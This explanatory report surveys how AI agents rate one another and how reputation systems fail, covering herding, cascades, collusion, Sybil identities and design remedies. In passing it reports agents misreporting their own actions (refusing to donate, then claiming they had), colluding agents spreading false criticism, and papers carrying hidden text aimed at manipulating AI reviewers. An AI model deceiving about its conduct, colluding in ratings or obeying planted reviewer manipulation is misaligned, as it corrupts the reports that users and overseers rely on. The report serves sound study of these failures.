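# Peer rating and reputation among AI agents: what goes wrong and which designs resist manipulation

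## How AI agents rate one another, and what the ratings decide

A reputation system collects ratings of its members' actions, combines them into a score for each member, and shows that score to others who must decide how to treat that member. People have used such systems online since the 1990s. On eBay, buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale and the site adds up the results. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, notes that researchers who examined those ratings found that nearly all were positive and that traders largely returned the positive ratings they received.

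AI agents now rate one another. An agent here is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that acts over many steps and deals with other agents. The rater is the agent that gives a rating, and the target is the agent or piece of work that receives it. A reputation score is a number that sums up an agent's past ratings. These systems usually lack ground truth, which is the correct answer or the real quality of the work, established without relying on the raters. When ground truth is easy to establish, an operator can check it directly and ratings add little. Ratings matter when ground truth is slow or hard to establish, or unavailable, but inaccurate ratings are then hard to tell from accurate ones.

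### Four settings

The most familiar way for agents to rate one another is by voting on a shared forum. Moltbook, a Reddit-style site for agents, opened in January 2026, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported in March that Meta had agreed to buy it. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers more than 4 million posts there and about 185,000 active agents. Agents vote posts up or down, and each author accumulates "karma", a running measure of approval. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) counted 3,156,630 upvotes and only 19,340 downvotes on posts from the first 40 days, whereas downvotes typically make up 10 to 20% of votes on Reddit. More than half of the posts (53.9%) got no upvotes. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) points out that Moltbook does not verify that an account is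 an autonomous agent, so some of the voters may be people.

Models also grade one another's answers. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), twelve language models each wrote 35 questions, answered all 420, and scored the other eleven models' answers from 1 to 10, producing 55,440 scores. On two test sets with known answers, the average peer score correlated strongly with accuracy, at 0.90 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and 0.87 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On the models' own questions, many of them open-ended, the correlation with one human's marks was 0.52. So peer ratings can be informative, at least when no rater has anything to gain.

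Reviewer agents also decide which work advances. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes an October 2025 conference where AI systems were both the main authors and the first reviewers. Three models read each of 253 complete papers and scored it from 1 to 6. The AI scores eliminated 174 papers. The 79 that averaged 4.0 or more went on to human experts, and the organisers accepted 48. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that hunted for software vulnerabilities and reviewed one another's findings on a shared forum. A separate arbiter agent then ruled on which findings were new and valid.

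The fourth setting is trade. Agents buy online services through a system called x402. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports 66 million automated payments on it between March and August 2026, at a median price of one cent. Anyone can list a service there under any description, so buyers need evidence of which providers are good. One source is ERC-8004, a public registry of agents and client feedback, which held over 150,000 feedback records by May 2026, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026). *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates the usual sequence of a sale. The seller knows the quality of the goods, but the buyer sees only the advertised quality and the seller's totals of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. After paying, the buyer learns the true quality and rates the sale +1 if the goods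 were at least as good as advertised and −1 if not.

### From ratings to a score

The simplest rule is net votes, the number of good ratings minus the number of bad ones. The mean divides the total by the number of ratings, so receiving more ratings does not by itself raise the score.

Pairwise comparison drops the rating scale. The rater picks the better of two targets, and the system derives a number from wins and losses, as in chess. Under the Elo method, the expected result for target A against target B is

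E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their current ratings. After the comparison, A's rating moves by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. With K = 32, a win over an equal adds 16 points and a win over a target rated 400 points higher adds 29. *PRD* (2023) was an early use of this method on language models that judged one another. Margalit and colleagues computed Elo ratings from the same scores that they had averaged, and the two rankings agreed only in part (a rank correlation of 0.755, where 1 means the same order). The choice of formula alone moved some models up or down.

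The Beta score starts from a guess and lets the evidence shift it:

(a + good) / (a + b + good + bad)

Here "good" and "bad" count the ratings received, and a and b are the numbers of imaginary good and bad ratings that every newcomer starts with. If a = b = 1, an unrated agent scores 0.5. The name comes from the Beta distribution. If an agent does a good job with some fixed but unknown probability, the formula gives the best estimate of that probability after the ratings so far. Designers often add a forgetting factor, which shrinks the old counts a little at each update so that recent conduct weighs more.

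Three invented agents show how far these rules can part. The mean counts a good rating as 1 and a bad one as 0.

| Agent | Good | Bad | Net votes | Mean | Beta score (a = b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 20 | **50** | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Y | 2 | 0 | 2 | **1.00** | 0.75 |
| Z | 19 | 1 | 18 | 0.95 | **0.91** |

Each rule ranks a different agent first. X ranks first by net votes because it has had a great many clients, although it disappointed twenty of them. Y has the highest mean, but from only two ratings, which its owner could have supplied from two spare accounts. The Beta score marks Y down for having so few ratings and ranks Z first.

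That last result depends on a and b. If a = 1 and b = 9, newcomers start at 0.10 and X (0.71) overtakes Z (0.67). A low starting score gives agents less reason to abandon a bad record. Under a = b = 1, an agent with three good ratings and eight bad ones scores 0.31, and it can get back to 0.50 by opening a new account. Prost describes an older system, Sporas, that gave every newcomer the minimum score so that no agent could gain by changing identity, but this rule also put honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

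### What a score controls

Moltbook's feeds rank posts by score, so a score affects how visible a post is. In a market, scores help agents choose partners. An operator can also require a minimum score for access to tools, such as those that let an agent run code or spend money.

Some systems give agents with better reputations more weight in a vote. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten agents that must find the centre of the circle x² − 6x + y² + 2y = 9. Seven honest agents submit the right answer, (3, −1). Three malicious agents with excellent records submit (3, 1). If each malicious agent has a weight of 0.9 because of its record and each honest agent has a weight of 0.3 (the weights are invented), the wrong answer wins by 2.7 to 2.1.

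A score can also serve as a training reward, in which case it changes the agent being rated. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes CycleResearcher, whose developers trained a reviewer model to supply the reward. The survey also reports audits in which AI reviewers favoured AI-written papers and confident overclaiming. A writing model trained on such a reviewer's scores will presumably learn to overclaim.

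In all these uses the score affects the ratings that come after it:

ratings → score → place in the feed, or share of the trades → who meets the target next, and what score they see beside it → new ratings → score …

In this feedback loop, a high score brings a target more raters and may also sway what they report. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that the first effect occurs on Moltbook, where early upvotes lift a post in the feed, which draws comments and then more upvotes. They found that a post's upvotes correlate with its number of comments (0.32) but hardly at all with its length (0.06). This evidence is only suggestive, because a good post would attract both comments and votes without any loop, and length is a poor measure of quality. In a market, the loop can also lock in a low score, since a seller with bad early ratings makes few sales and so gets few chances to correct them.

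### Error, herding and strategy

A score can be wrong because raters made mistakes, followed one another's ratings, or misreported on purpose. A remedy for one of these causes can be useless against another.

An honest error is a wrong rating that the rater believes is right. At Agents4Science, GPT-5 gave the papers an average score of 2.30 on a six-point scale, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same papers 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them 4.23. Because all three models reviewed every paper, a constant difference in severity does not affect the ranking. If each paper had been assigned one reviewer at random, the choice of reviewer could have changed its score by almost two points. The standard remedy is calibration, which rescales each rater's scores to a common average and spread.

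Adding raters also helps, but only to the extent that their errors differ. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had five AI judges compare nine systems and checked each judge's ranking against one from human votes. Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The judges scored between 0.17 and 0.89, and their majority vote scored 0.78, lower than the two best judges.

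Herding means copying earlier agents' choices or ratings. If nine raters who are each right 70% of the time judge independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If eight of them copy the first, the majority is right only 70% of the time, but the nine identical ratings look like overwhelming evidence. Hiding earlier ratings can fix this, but calibration can't, because the eight never reported what they themselves would have concluded.

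Agents can also agree without copying one another. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents on the same model started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them named a code branch "mvp-game-loop". Raters that share a model may likewise make the same mistakes, and hiding the ratings does not prevent this correlated error.

Strategic misreporting is when a rater knowingly gives a false rating because it gains by doing so. Margalit and colleagues left out self-ratings but note that a model could still improve its own rank by marking down its rivals. Calibration does little to prevent this, because a rater can mark down a strong rival, mark up a weak one, and keep an ordinary average. The remedy has to change what the rater stands to gain or remove its influence over the result. Those being rated can also try to manipulate ratings. Two papers at Agents4Science contained text meant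 to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the organisers' automated scan caught them.

The final scores rarely show which cause produced them. Downvotes on Moltbook could be scarce because of lenient judgement, imitation or an exchange of favours. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest instead that voting there is weak because agents work through a checklist, fetched every half hour, that did not explicitly include voting.

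An experimenter can separate error, herding and strategy by giving one rater the same work under different conditions. Error is the distance between the rating and ground truth when the rater works alone and has nothing to gain. Herding is a shift towards other ratings once the rater sees them, though this may be sensible when the other raters have information it lacks. Strategy is a change in the rating once the rater has a stake in the outcome. Researchers measure these changes against an independent baseline, which is the set of ratings a whole population gives when no rater sees anyone else's.

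### The failures by name, and five views on design

These terms recur throughout:

- An information cascade is herding so complete that later ratings no longer reflect the raters' own evidence.
- Sycophantic convergence occurs when agents come to agree by deferring to one another or to a reviewer, without new evidence.
- Collusion is coordination among raters, open or tacit, to raise their own side's scores above what the work deserves.
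- Sabotage is rating a competitor's work below what it deserves.
- Sybil identities are many accounts that one party runs and passes off as independent raters.
- Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one.
- An uninformative equilibrium is a stable outcome in which raters ignore the work, for example by all reporting "good".
- Capture occurs when a few agents gain enough influence to set the scores of a whole population.

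Designers of rating systems disagree about which of these problems to worry about most, and they hold five views. The most favourable is that mutual rating makes agent populations work better; without it, as Anthropic's researchers put it, agents "enter the market with no reputation to lose". Designers who worry mainly about herding would hide earlier ratings from each rater. A proposal from economics is to pay raters for informative ratings, measuring how informative a rating is by how it relates to other raters' reports. A view from computer security is that ratings should count only if they come from identities that are hard to fake. The fifth view is that ratings should be tied to outside checks, such as spot checks that compare a sample of ratings with a trusted assessment. These checks restore some ground truth, but someone has to pay for them.

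## The view that mutual rating makes agent populations work better

Supporters of mutual rating expect agents to behave better when they know they will be rated, because an agent with a bad record will lose partners later. They also expect ratings to help agents find good work that they cannot check for themselves. Researchers have tested both claims, though mostly with raters that had little reason to lie.

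### Why a good record can repay its cost

Many exchanges require one agent to give something up so that another can gain more than the first loses. If the two will meet again, the one that received help can return it. One option for agents that meet only once is indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those that have helped others. This works only if information about past conduct spreads among the agents.

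Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, who model the evolution of cooperation, showed in 1998 how far word has to spread. Suppose that helping costs the helper c and is worth b to the recipient. Every other agent helps its partner unless it knows that the partner has refused to help someone, and it knows the partner's record with probability q. Over one turn as helper and one as recipient, the average payoffs are:

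- b − c for an agent that always helps
- (1 − q) × b for an agent that never helps, since agents that do not know its record still help it

Helping yields a higher average payoff than refusing when q > c/b, where q is the chance that an agent knows another's record, c is what the helper gives up, and b is what the recipient gains. If c = 1 and b = 5, q must exceed 0.2. When one agent in ten knows the record, a refuser averages 4.5 and a helper averages 4. When half of them know it, the refuser averages 2.5 and the helper still averages 4. A public score can raise q close to 1, which is the main argument for peer rating.

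The calculation assumes that records are true. If agents also mistake a helper for a refuser with probability f, the helper's payoff falls to (1 − f) × b − c, and helping is the better strategy only when q − f > c/b. With the same b and c and q = 0.5, false reports that raise f to 0.3 eliminate the advantage of helping.

### Self-interested agents with a public log

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested whether language models respond to these incentives. They had nine agents, all running the same model, play a donation game with c = 1 and b = 5, and told each agent to care only about its own long-run payoff. No pair met twice, so a recipient could never repay its donor. In one version, the recipient could not tell anyone what the donor had done. In the other, called ALIGN, the recipient posted a message about the donor to a log that every agent could read, choosing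 one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism.

Without the log, six of the eight models never donated. With it, all eight donated in 60% to 100% of rounds, and five donated in at least 94%.

Models that stopped donating when it no longer benefited them are better evidence that reputation was at work. Every agent in this game can read every report, so whether donating is worthwhile depends on how much an agent values later payoffs. Suppose a payoff one round later is worth γ times as much as the same payoff now. An agent that keeps donating loses 1, gains 5 in the next round, loses 1 in the round after that, and so on, for a discounted total of (5γ − 1)/(1 − γ²). An agent that refuses gets nothing from then on if the others never forgive it. Donating therefore does at least as well as refusing when γ is at least 0.2, which is again c/b.

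The researchers told the agents which γ to use. DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode never donated at γ = 0.1, donated in 80% of rounds at 0.5, and donated every time at 0.99. GPT-4o mini donated in at least 99% of rounds at all three values. GPT-4o mini's cooperation is poor evidence for the value of reputation, because it donated even when donating was a losing move.

The prompts in the main runs also included advice on how to reason about the game's equilibria. Without that advice, DeepSeek's reasoning mode still donated every time, but Kimi-K2's donation rate fell from 73% to 46%.

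The effect disappeared when the agents knew that the game would last exactly 36 rounds. The four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models then donated in at most 2% of rounds, even with the log. Nobody can punish a refusal in the last round, so refusing is the best move there. The same reasoning applies to the round before, and so on back to the start. Real markets rarely have an announced final round, but an agent whose owner is about to retire it or give it a new identity is in much the same position.

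Zhu and colleagues also simulated a market in which six buyers reviewed six sellers. With DeepSeek's reasoning mode, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99%. With GPT-4o mini the share rose only from 0% to 13%, and the agents earned about as much as before.

The form of the rating also affected donation rates. When recipients could post only a 0 or a 1, with no agreed meaning, o4-mini's donation rate fell from 98% to 20%. It rose to 99% when the prompt explained that 1 meant approval. With the same explanation, Qwen3 reached only 36%, compared with 69% when recipients wrote messages. Bare scores seem to work for some models but not others, and only when agents know what the scores mean.

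### First-hand experience and gossip

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025; MASs are multi-agent systems) describes RepuNet, a system in which agents choose their partners as well. Each of its 20 agents keeps a private file with a short description and a score from −1 to 1 for every agent it has dealt with or heard about. After an encounter, an agent updates its view of its partner and of its own standing, decides whether to keep the partner as a contact, and may gossip about it to a third agent. The listener judges how credible the gossip is, partly from the gossiper's reputation, and may cut its own tie with the target.

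The researchers ran this system in three scenarios. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the second, agents could join a scheme to cut electricity use, which helped everyone but inconvenienced those who joined. In the third, one agent entrusted money to another, which doubled it and could then return less than it had promised. The table gives average cooperation over the last five rounds of five runs on GPT-4o mini.

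| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Electricity scheme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation files, no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip, no reputation files | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added only two to four percentage points to what agents achieved from their own experience. In a population of 20, agents can learn a lot about one another directly. Second-hand reports would probably matter more in a market of thousands of strangers, but RepuNet does not test that. About 90% of the gossip was positive, much like ratings on eBay, so agents rarely warned one another about bad partners.

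The prompts may account for some of the cooperation. Ren and colleagues described half of the agents as altruistic. Including altruists was not enough to sustain cooperation (bottom row), but the experiment does not establish how much a wholly self-interested population would cooperate. The reputation prompts also had agents judge themselves and others on "pro-sociality", the inclination to help and cooperate. This may have reminded them to cooperate, apart from any fear of losing partners.

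In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) varied how far opinions spread among 15 agents. The agents were small neural networks, not language models, and learned by trial and error which actions bring reward. They played 1,000 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in groups of five, reshuffled every round. They learned to defect when there was no reputation system, but cooperated in about 95% of rounds when there was one. How far opinions spread made little difference.

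This figure is less impressive than it looks, because Wu and Silva added each agent's reputation, a number between −1 and 1, directly to its reward. Defecting in this game earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the others do, but an agent with the best reputation receives 2 more per round than one with the worst. A steady cooperator could therefore earn more than a defector even if no other agent ever looked at its reputation. The experiment shows that learning agents respond to a direct reward for having a good reputation. It is much weaker evidence that better treatment by others would be enough to make a good reputation worth earning.

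In Wu and Silva's second environment, Harvest, how widely agents shared their opinions did affect the results. Ten agents gathered apples that grew back only where some remained, and could briefly suspend one another from play. Reputation more than doubled the harvest per agent. Broadcasting opinions to all agents raised the harvest further and made it more sustainable, but the harvest was divided less equally. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation then becomes a target for everyone, and that repeated suspensions give it little chance to recover. When agents shared opinions only with those nearby, they kept most of the gain without the loss of equality.

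### How well peer scores measure quality

The best evidence that peer ratings carry information comes from *Agents-as-Peers*, in which twelve models scored one another's answers. On the two test sets with known answers, peer scores had correlations of about 0.9 with accuracy. Margalit and colleagues found that the scores models gave themselves tracked accuracy less closely, with a correlation of only 0.538 on TruthfulQA.

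The gap between peer scores and self-scores may be only partly due to models favouring themselves. Nearly the same panel judges every model, but each self-score comes from a different judge with its own standards. Self-scores would therefore be harder to compare even if no model favoured itself.

To measure what else sways the scores, Margalit and colleagues had the models judge the answers to their own 420 questions three times. They hid the names and shuffled the order of the answers, then showed the names, and then hid the names but kept the order fixed. They found four effects:

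- **Self.** Most models scored their own answers higher than their peers did. This self-preference is one possible cause of unfair ratings.
- **Identity.** Showing the names raised some models' scores and lowered others'.
- **Position.** The model whose answers always came first scored 0.39 points higher, on the ten-point scale, than it did when the order was shuffled. The largest loss in any later position was 0.16. Each position belonged to one model throughout, so part of the effect may be due to the model.
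- **Severity.** Models with higher peer scores tended to be harsher judges (a correlation of −0.685, from only twelve models). Correcting for severity moved no model by more than two places.

An operator can easily deal with most of this by hiding names, shuffling answers, dropping self-scores and having every judge score every target. Even with names hidden, a model may still recognise its own style.

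The correlation of 0.520 with human marks is harder to dismiss. It concerns 540 individual answers, whereas the higher figures concern averages for whole models. An average over 264 TruthfulQA questions and eleven judges pools about 2,900 scores, so many errors on single answers cancel out. Peer scores therefore look better suited to ranking models than to judging a particular answer. On a forum or at a conference, each score concerns one post or paper, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. It is still only a rough guide, because a single author did the marking and gave 90% of the answers at least 7 out of 10, which left little variation for the peer scores to match.

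### A swarm that reviewed its own findings

Anthropic's team of 45 vulnerability-hunting agents comes closer to ordinary work. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same prompt, and together they searched 15 open-source projects. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 vulnerabilities, while agents working independently in parallel found 21.

Peer review may have contributed to this result, but the comparison can't show whether it did. The swarm used 27 million tokens (units of text a model processes), while the independent agents used 6.5 million. The researchers also told the independent agents to look in each project's core code, while the swarm could look anywhere. About half of the vulnerabilities the swarm found were outside the core. When Anthropic counted only vulnerabilities in the core, the two methods found about the same number per token.

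The swarm's members also built tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw and shared information on their forum, any of which could have helped even without peer review. A separate arbiter made the final decision on each finding. To isolate the effect of peer review, researchers would have to run a second swarm with the same budget, forum and search area but no reviewing, and Anthropic reported no such run.

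### Which results survive dishonest raters

The main objection to this work is that it mostly assumes or encourages honest rating. Wu and Silva assumed that agents share their true opinions. The judges in *Agents-as-Peers* were told to score by a rubric and had no stake in the ranking. Ren and colleagues let listeners doubt gossip but did not deliberately include any liars.

The theory behind ALIGN also gives agents very little reason to report honestly. In the cooperative equilibrium that Zhu and colleagues describe, a recipient's report affects how others treat the donor but not the recipient's own payoff, so the recipient gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth. Even a small gain from lying, such as damage to a competitor, would make lying the better choice. Zhu and colleagues also prove that universal refusal remains an equilibrium with the log in place, because no single agent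 gains by heeding the reports if every other donor ignores them.

One experiment tested ALIGN against two colluding agents that never donated, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders. Agents running on the more capable models compared the reports with their own experience and stopped helping the pair.

Results were worse in a second experiment, where donors could publish their own account of what they had done alongside the recipient's report. DeepSeek's reasoning mode and o4-mini still donated in 100% and 94% of rounds, but donation rates fell from 69% to 0% for Qwen3, from 73% to 22% for Kimi-K2, and from 94% to 15% for LLaMA 4 Maverick. Donors on these three models often refused to donate and then claimed they had. The results seem to show that robustness depends heavily on the model, since cooperation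 largely collapsed in three of the eight populations, though Zhu and colleagues take them as a sign of general robustness.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may cope better. Anthropic tested this kind of vigilance by giving an agent four sources of information, one of which lied at a fixed rate, without warning the agent that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

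RepuNet's result without gossip depends least on honest raters, because the agents had no second-hand reports to falsify. Cooperation there stayed between 81% and 96%. But this protection works only for agents that meet often enough to judge each other directly. Wu and Silva's runs without broadcasting are less reassuring, because the reward still depended on an average of everyone's opinions. ALIGN's results hold for the strongest reasoning models, at least against a couple of liars. Weighting reports by the reporter's record and verifying some of them might protect weaker models too.

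The high correlations in *Agents-as-Peers* came from raters with nothing to gain. Margalit and colleagues suggest that if models learn to compete for rank, the rules would need to be designed for strategic raters.

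## The view that raters should not see earlier ratings

Even honest raters can produce a misleading score if they see one another's ratings. A score is useful because it combines what many raters noticed separately. But most rating sites show the current score beside the work being rated, and a visitor who relies on that score adds little information to it. The proposed remedy is to show raters only the work.

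### How two ratings can settle all the rest

The theory dates from two 1992 papers. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, gives the example of a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper. No referee judges perfectly, so the earlier rejection is evidence that should tilt the second referee towards rejecting. A third referee who hears of both rejections has more reason to reject, even if the second mostly deferred to the first. Banerjee independently reached a similar conclusion in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*. In both papers, the people who copy are rational and want only to be right.

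Suppose, for example, that a piece of work is equally likely to be good or bad, and raters judge it one at a time. Each rater forms a private impression, or signal, that is right 70% of the time, and sees the earlier ratings but not the signals behind them. The rater then reports whichever rating, "good" or "bad", is more likely to be correct.

1. The first rater has only its own signal and reports it.
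2. If the second rater's signal agrees with the first rating, it reports the same. If not, the two signals cancel out and the odds are even. Assume that it then reports its own signal. Either way, its rating reveals what it saw.
3. Suppose that the first two ratings are both "good" and the third rater's signal is bad. It now has two good signals and one bad one. One good signal cancels the bad one, and the remaining good signal makes the work 70% likely to be good. In odds, (7/3) × (7/3) × (3/7) = 7/3. The third rater reports "good" against its own signal.
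4. The fourth rater can work out that the third would have reported "good" whatever it saw, so the third rating tells it nothing. It has the same two informative ratings to go on and makes the same choice, as does every rater after it.

From the third rating on, this is an information cascade. If the first two ratings differ, they cancel out, and the third rater is in the position that the first was in. For a piece of work that is in fact good, the possibilities for each pair of raters are:

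| Signals of the pair | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | Everyone after them reports "good" |
| Both wrong | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | Everyone after them reports "bad" |
| One of each | 0.42 | The next pair starts afresh |

Eventually some pair agrees, and the chance that it agrees on the wrong answer is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. In the version that Bikhchandani and colleagues use, a rater with evenly balanced evidence tosses a coin, which raises the chance to about 25%.

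If 101 raters of the same quality work independently, their majority is wrong about 1.3 times in 100,000. If they see one another's ratings, it is wrong about 16% of the time, because on average only the first three or four ratings add information and the rest repeat them. The 101 ratings look nearly unanimous, but their majority is only about as reliable as that of five independent raters.

No single rater has a reason to behave differently. A late rater that copies is right 84% of the time, compared with 70% if it trusts its own signal. But it ignores the value its own signal would have had for later raters, and Banerjee shows that this makes the outcome inefficient.

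Cascades are also fragile. In this example, a thousand identical ratings provide no more evidence than the two that started the cascade. If someone then publishes a negative result from a test that is right 90% of the time, the probability that the work is good falls from 84% to 38%. Raters would go back to using their own signals.

A crowd of raters can stay wrong largely because each rater sees earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this with a case in which everyone can see the earlier signals. A rater may still go against its own signal, but that signal joins the common pool, and a long enough run of contrary signals reverses the crowd. This is a reason for a rating system to collect what each rater found, such as a failed test or an error in a proof, along with its verdict.

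### Music Lab

The model assumes that raters reason perfectly and know how accurate the others are. People do neither, so experiments are needed to find out whether they herd in practice.

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs, and its downloads served as an independent baseline. The researchers randomly assigned the other visitors to eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. Because the worlds had the same songs and similar visitors, large differences between them had to come from visitors influencing one another.

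The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a grid, in a new random order for each visitor, and then in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger with the ranked column, though the change of layout may account for part of that. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but "any other result was possible".

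In a follow-up published in 2008, Salganik and Watts showed visitors false download counts. They let two worlds run normally for a while, then inverted the ranking by swapping the counts within 24 pairs of songs, so that the most popular song went to the bottom with the lowest count and the least popular went to the top with the highest. The false counts attracted extra downloads to the weaker songs but did not keep those songs on top, according to a reanalysis by van de Rijt (2019), *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*. In each of the 20 pairs where the swap had favoured the worse song, the better song gained ground afterwards. The song that had been most popular restarted at the bottom of a list that visitors had to scroll through. Among the second half of visitors, it still beat the song that had taken its place, by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the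 other.

### One vote, assigned at random

A comment with many votes may be good, or its early votes may have attracted the later ones. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor separated these explanations in an experiment published in 2013. It ran for five months on a news-discussion site similar to Reddit and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. The researchers randomly gave some new comments one upvote and others one downvote, and left the rest alone for comparison. Random assignment made the groups equally good on average, so any later difference had to come from that one vote.

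The upvote made the first person who viewed a comment 32% more likely to upvote it too. It raised final ratings by 25% on average, according to the abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*. The downvote had no such effect, because users tended to correct it. They did not correct the false upvotes, and downvoted the inflated comments no more often than ordinary ones, according to *Meta*, a forum post about karma that quotes the paper.

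*Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) described the result as path dependence, because the final score depends partly on which ratings came first. Given the asymmetry, an agent on a site like this one would gain more by planting an early upvote on its own post than by planting a downvote on a rival's. Moltbook may be especially exposed because only downvotes can lower an inflated score, and they are rare there.

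The site did not sort comments by popularity, so the 25% effect comes from seeing the vote alone. A site that also moves popular comments up the page would probably show a larger effect. Herding was detectable in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun". Technical subjects may show less herding because quality is easier to judge, but that does not explain the result for "fun".

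### When a crowd corrects itself

The main reply to these arguments is that a false lead usually fades. Van de Rijt accepts that people follow earlier choices and asks how strongly they would have to do so for a false lead to last. Suppose A is the worse of two options, meaning that fewer people pick it when they choose alone. A's lead can last only if the probability that the next person picks A is at least as high as A's share of past choices.

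Suppose 15% of people would pick A if left alone, but by accident 95% of the early choices go to A. If people give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd, the next group picks A 55% of the time, halfway between 15% and 95%. If this group is as large as the first, A's overall share drops to 75%. The group after that picks A only 45% of the time, and the share keeps falling. Herding in this example is strong enough to more than triple the choices for A at first, but the error still disappears.

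Laboratory tests of the cascade model fit this pattern. In one experiment by Goeree and colleagues, participants earned money for guessing which of two urns their coloured balls came from. Each participant saw their own ball and everyone's earlier guesses. When about 90% of earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of participants also guessed wrong, compared with 57% when about 64% were wrong. Participants trusted their own ball more than they should have in theory, so their guesses kept adding new information to the record. Raters that reasoned more correctly would have been more likely to stay in a wrong cascade.

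Van de Rijt compared the first half of the downloads in each Music Lab world with the second half. The second half matched the independent ranking better in 15 of the 16 worlds. He also ran a new experiment in which 5,068 people chose between paired options, such as wallpapers, songs or invented presidential candidates. It ran long enough for each option's share to settle. False counts gave the less appealing option in each pair about 93% of the past choices. About half of the first 100 participants followed the false counts, but the better option eventually took the lead in all seven pairs.

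The exceptions arose when popularity also controlled what people could see, because even independent-minded raters can't correct a score if they can't find the alternatives. In another version, each participant saw only the options that two randomly drawn predecessors had chosen, and had no choice if both had chosen the same one. The worse option stayed ahead in two of the seven pairs in this version.

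A mistake can also last when people can see all the options. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *The marginal majority effect*, point out that some people care mainly about which option is ahead, however small its lead. The chance that someone picks an option then jumps when it moves from just behind to just ahead. If this jump is larger than the difference between the two options' chances of being picked when they are equally popular, a worse option that gets ahead can stay ahead indefinitely.

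For example, suppose people pick A 45% of the time and B 55% of the time when the two are level, so d = 0.10. Half of the jump M applies on either side of the tie. If M = 0.20, a slight lead raises A's chance from 45% to 55%. That is more than A's current share of just over 50%, so its lead grows. If M = 0.06, a slight lead raises A's chance only to 48%, and the lead shrinks. Gelastopoulos and colleagues reanalysed three sets of experiments, on political opinions, factual questions and matters of taste, and found that lock-in occurred whenever M exceeded d and rarely otherwise.

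The condition is easiest to meet when two options are close in appeal, so the wrong winner will often be nearly as good as the right one. It also suggests that showing raters a "top answer" badge is risky, because they can see which answer is ahead but not by how much.

Self-correction offers only limited protection. It brings a crowd back to what its members would have chosen independently, which may not be correct. If most raters misjudge a proof when they read it alone, a self-correcting score will settle on the wrong verdict. Self-correction also requires many raters. The false counts in van de Rijt's experiment gave the worse option a lead of roughly 110 choices. If later participants prefer the better option by 60% to 40%, it takes about 550 of them to erase that lead. Most posts on a forum like Moltbook never attract that many votes. AI agents also seem less resistant to herding than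 people are. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated Music Lab with language models and found that they generally herded more than people and corrected themselves less reliably.

### Ways to keep raters independent

The most direct remedy is to collect each rating before showing the score. This restores the conditions under which 101 raters are almost never wrong, provided that their errors are independent. But agents can learn a hidden score in other ways. On Moltbook, for example, hiding the number would achieve little because an agent could infer a high score from a post's position in the feed, its reply count or other agents' comments. An agent with several accounts could also cast a throwaway rating from one of them to see the score. The operator would have to withhold the score from everyone until rating closes,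 and keep it out of the ranking too. If raters can revise their ratings after the score appears, the operator should keep the first version as the independent one.

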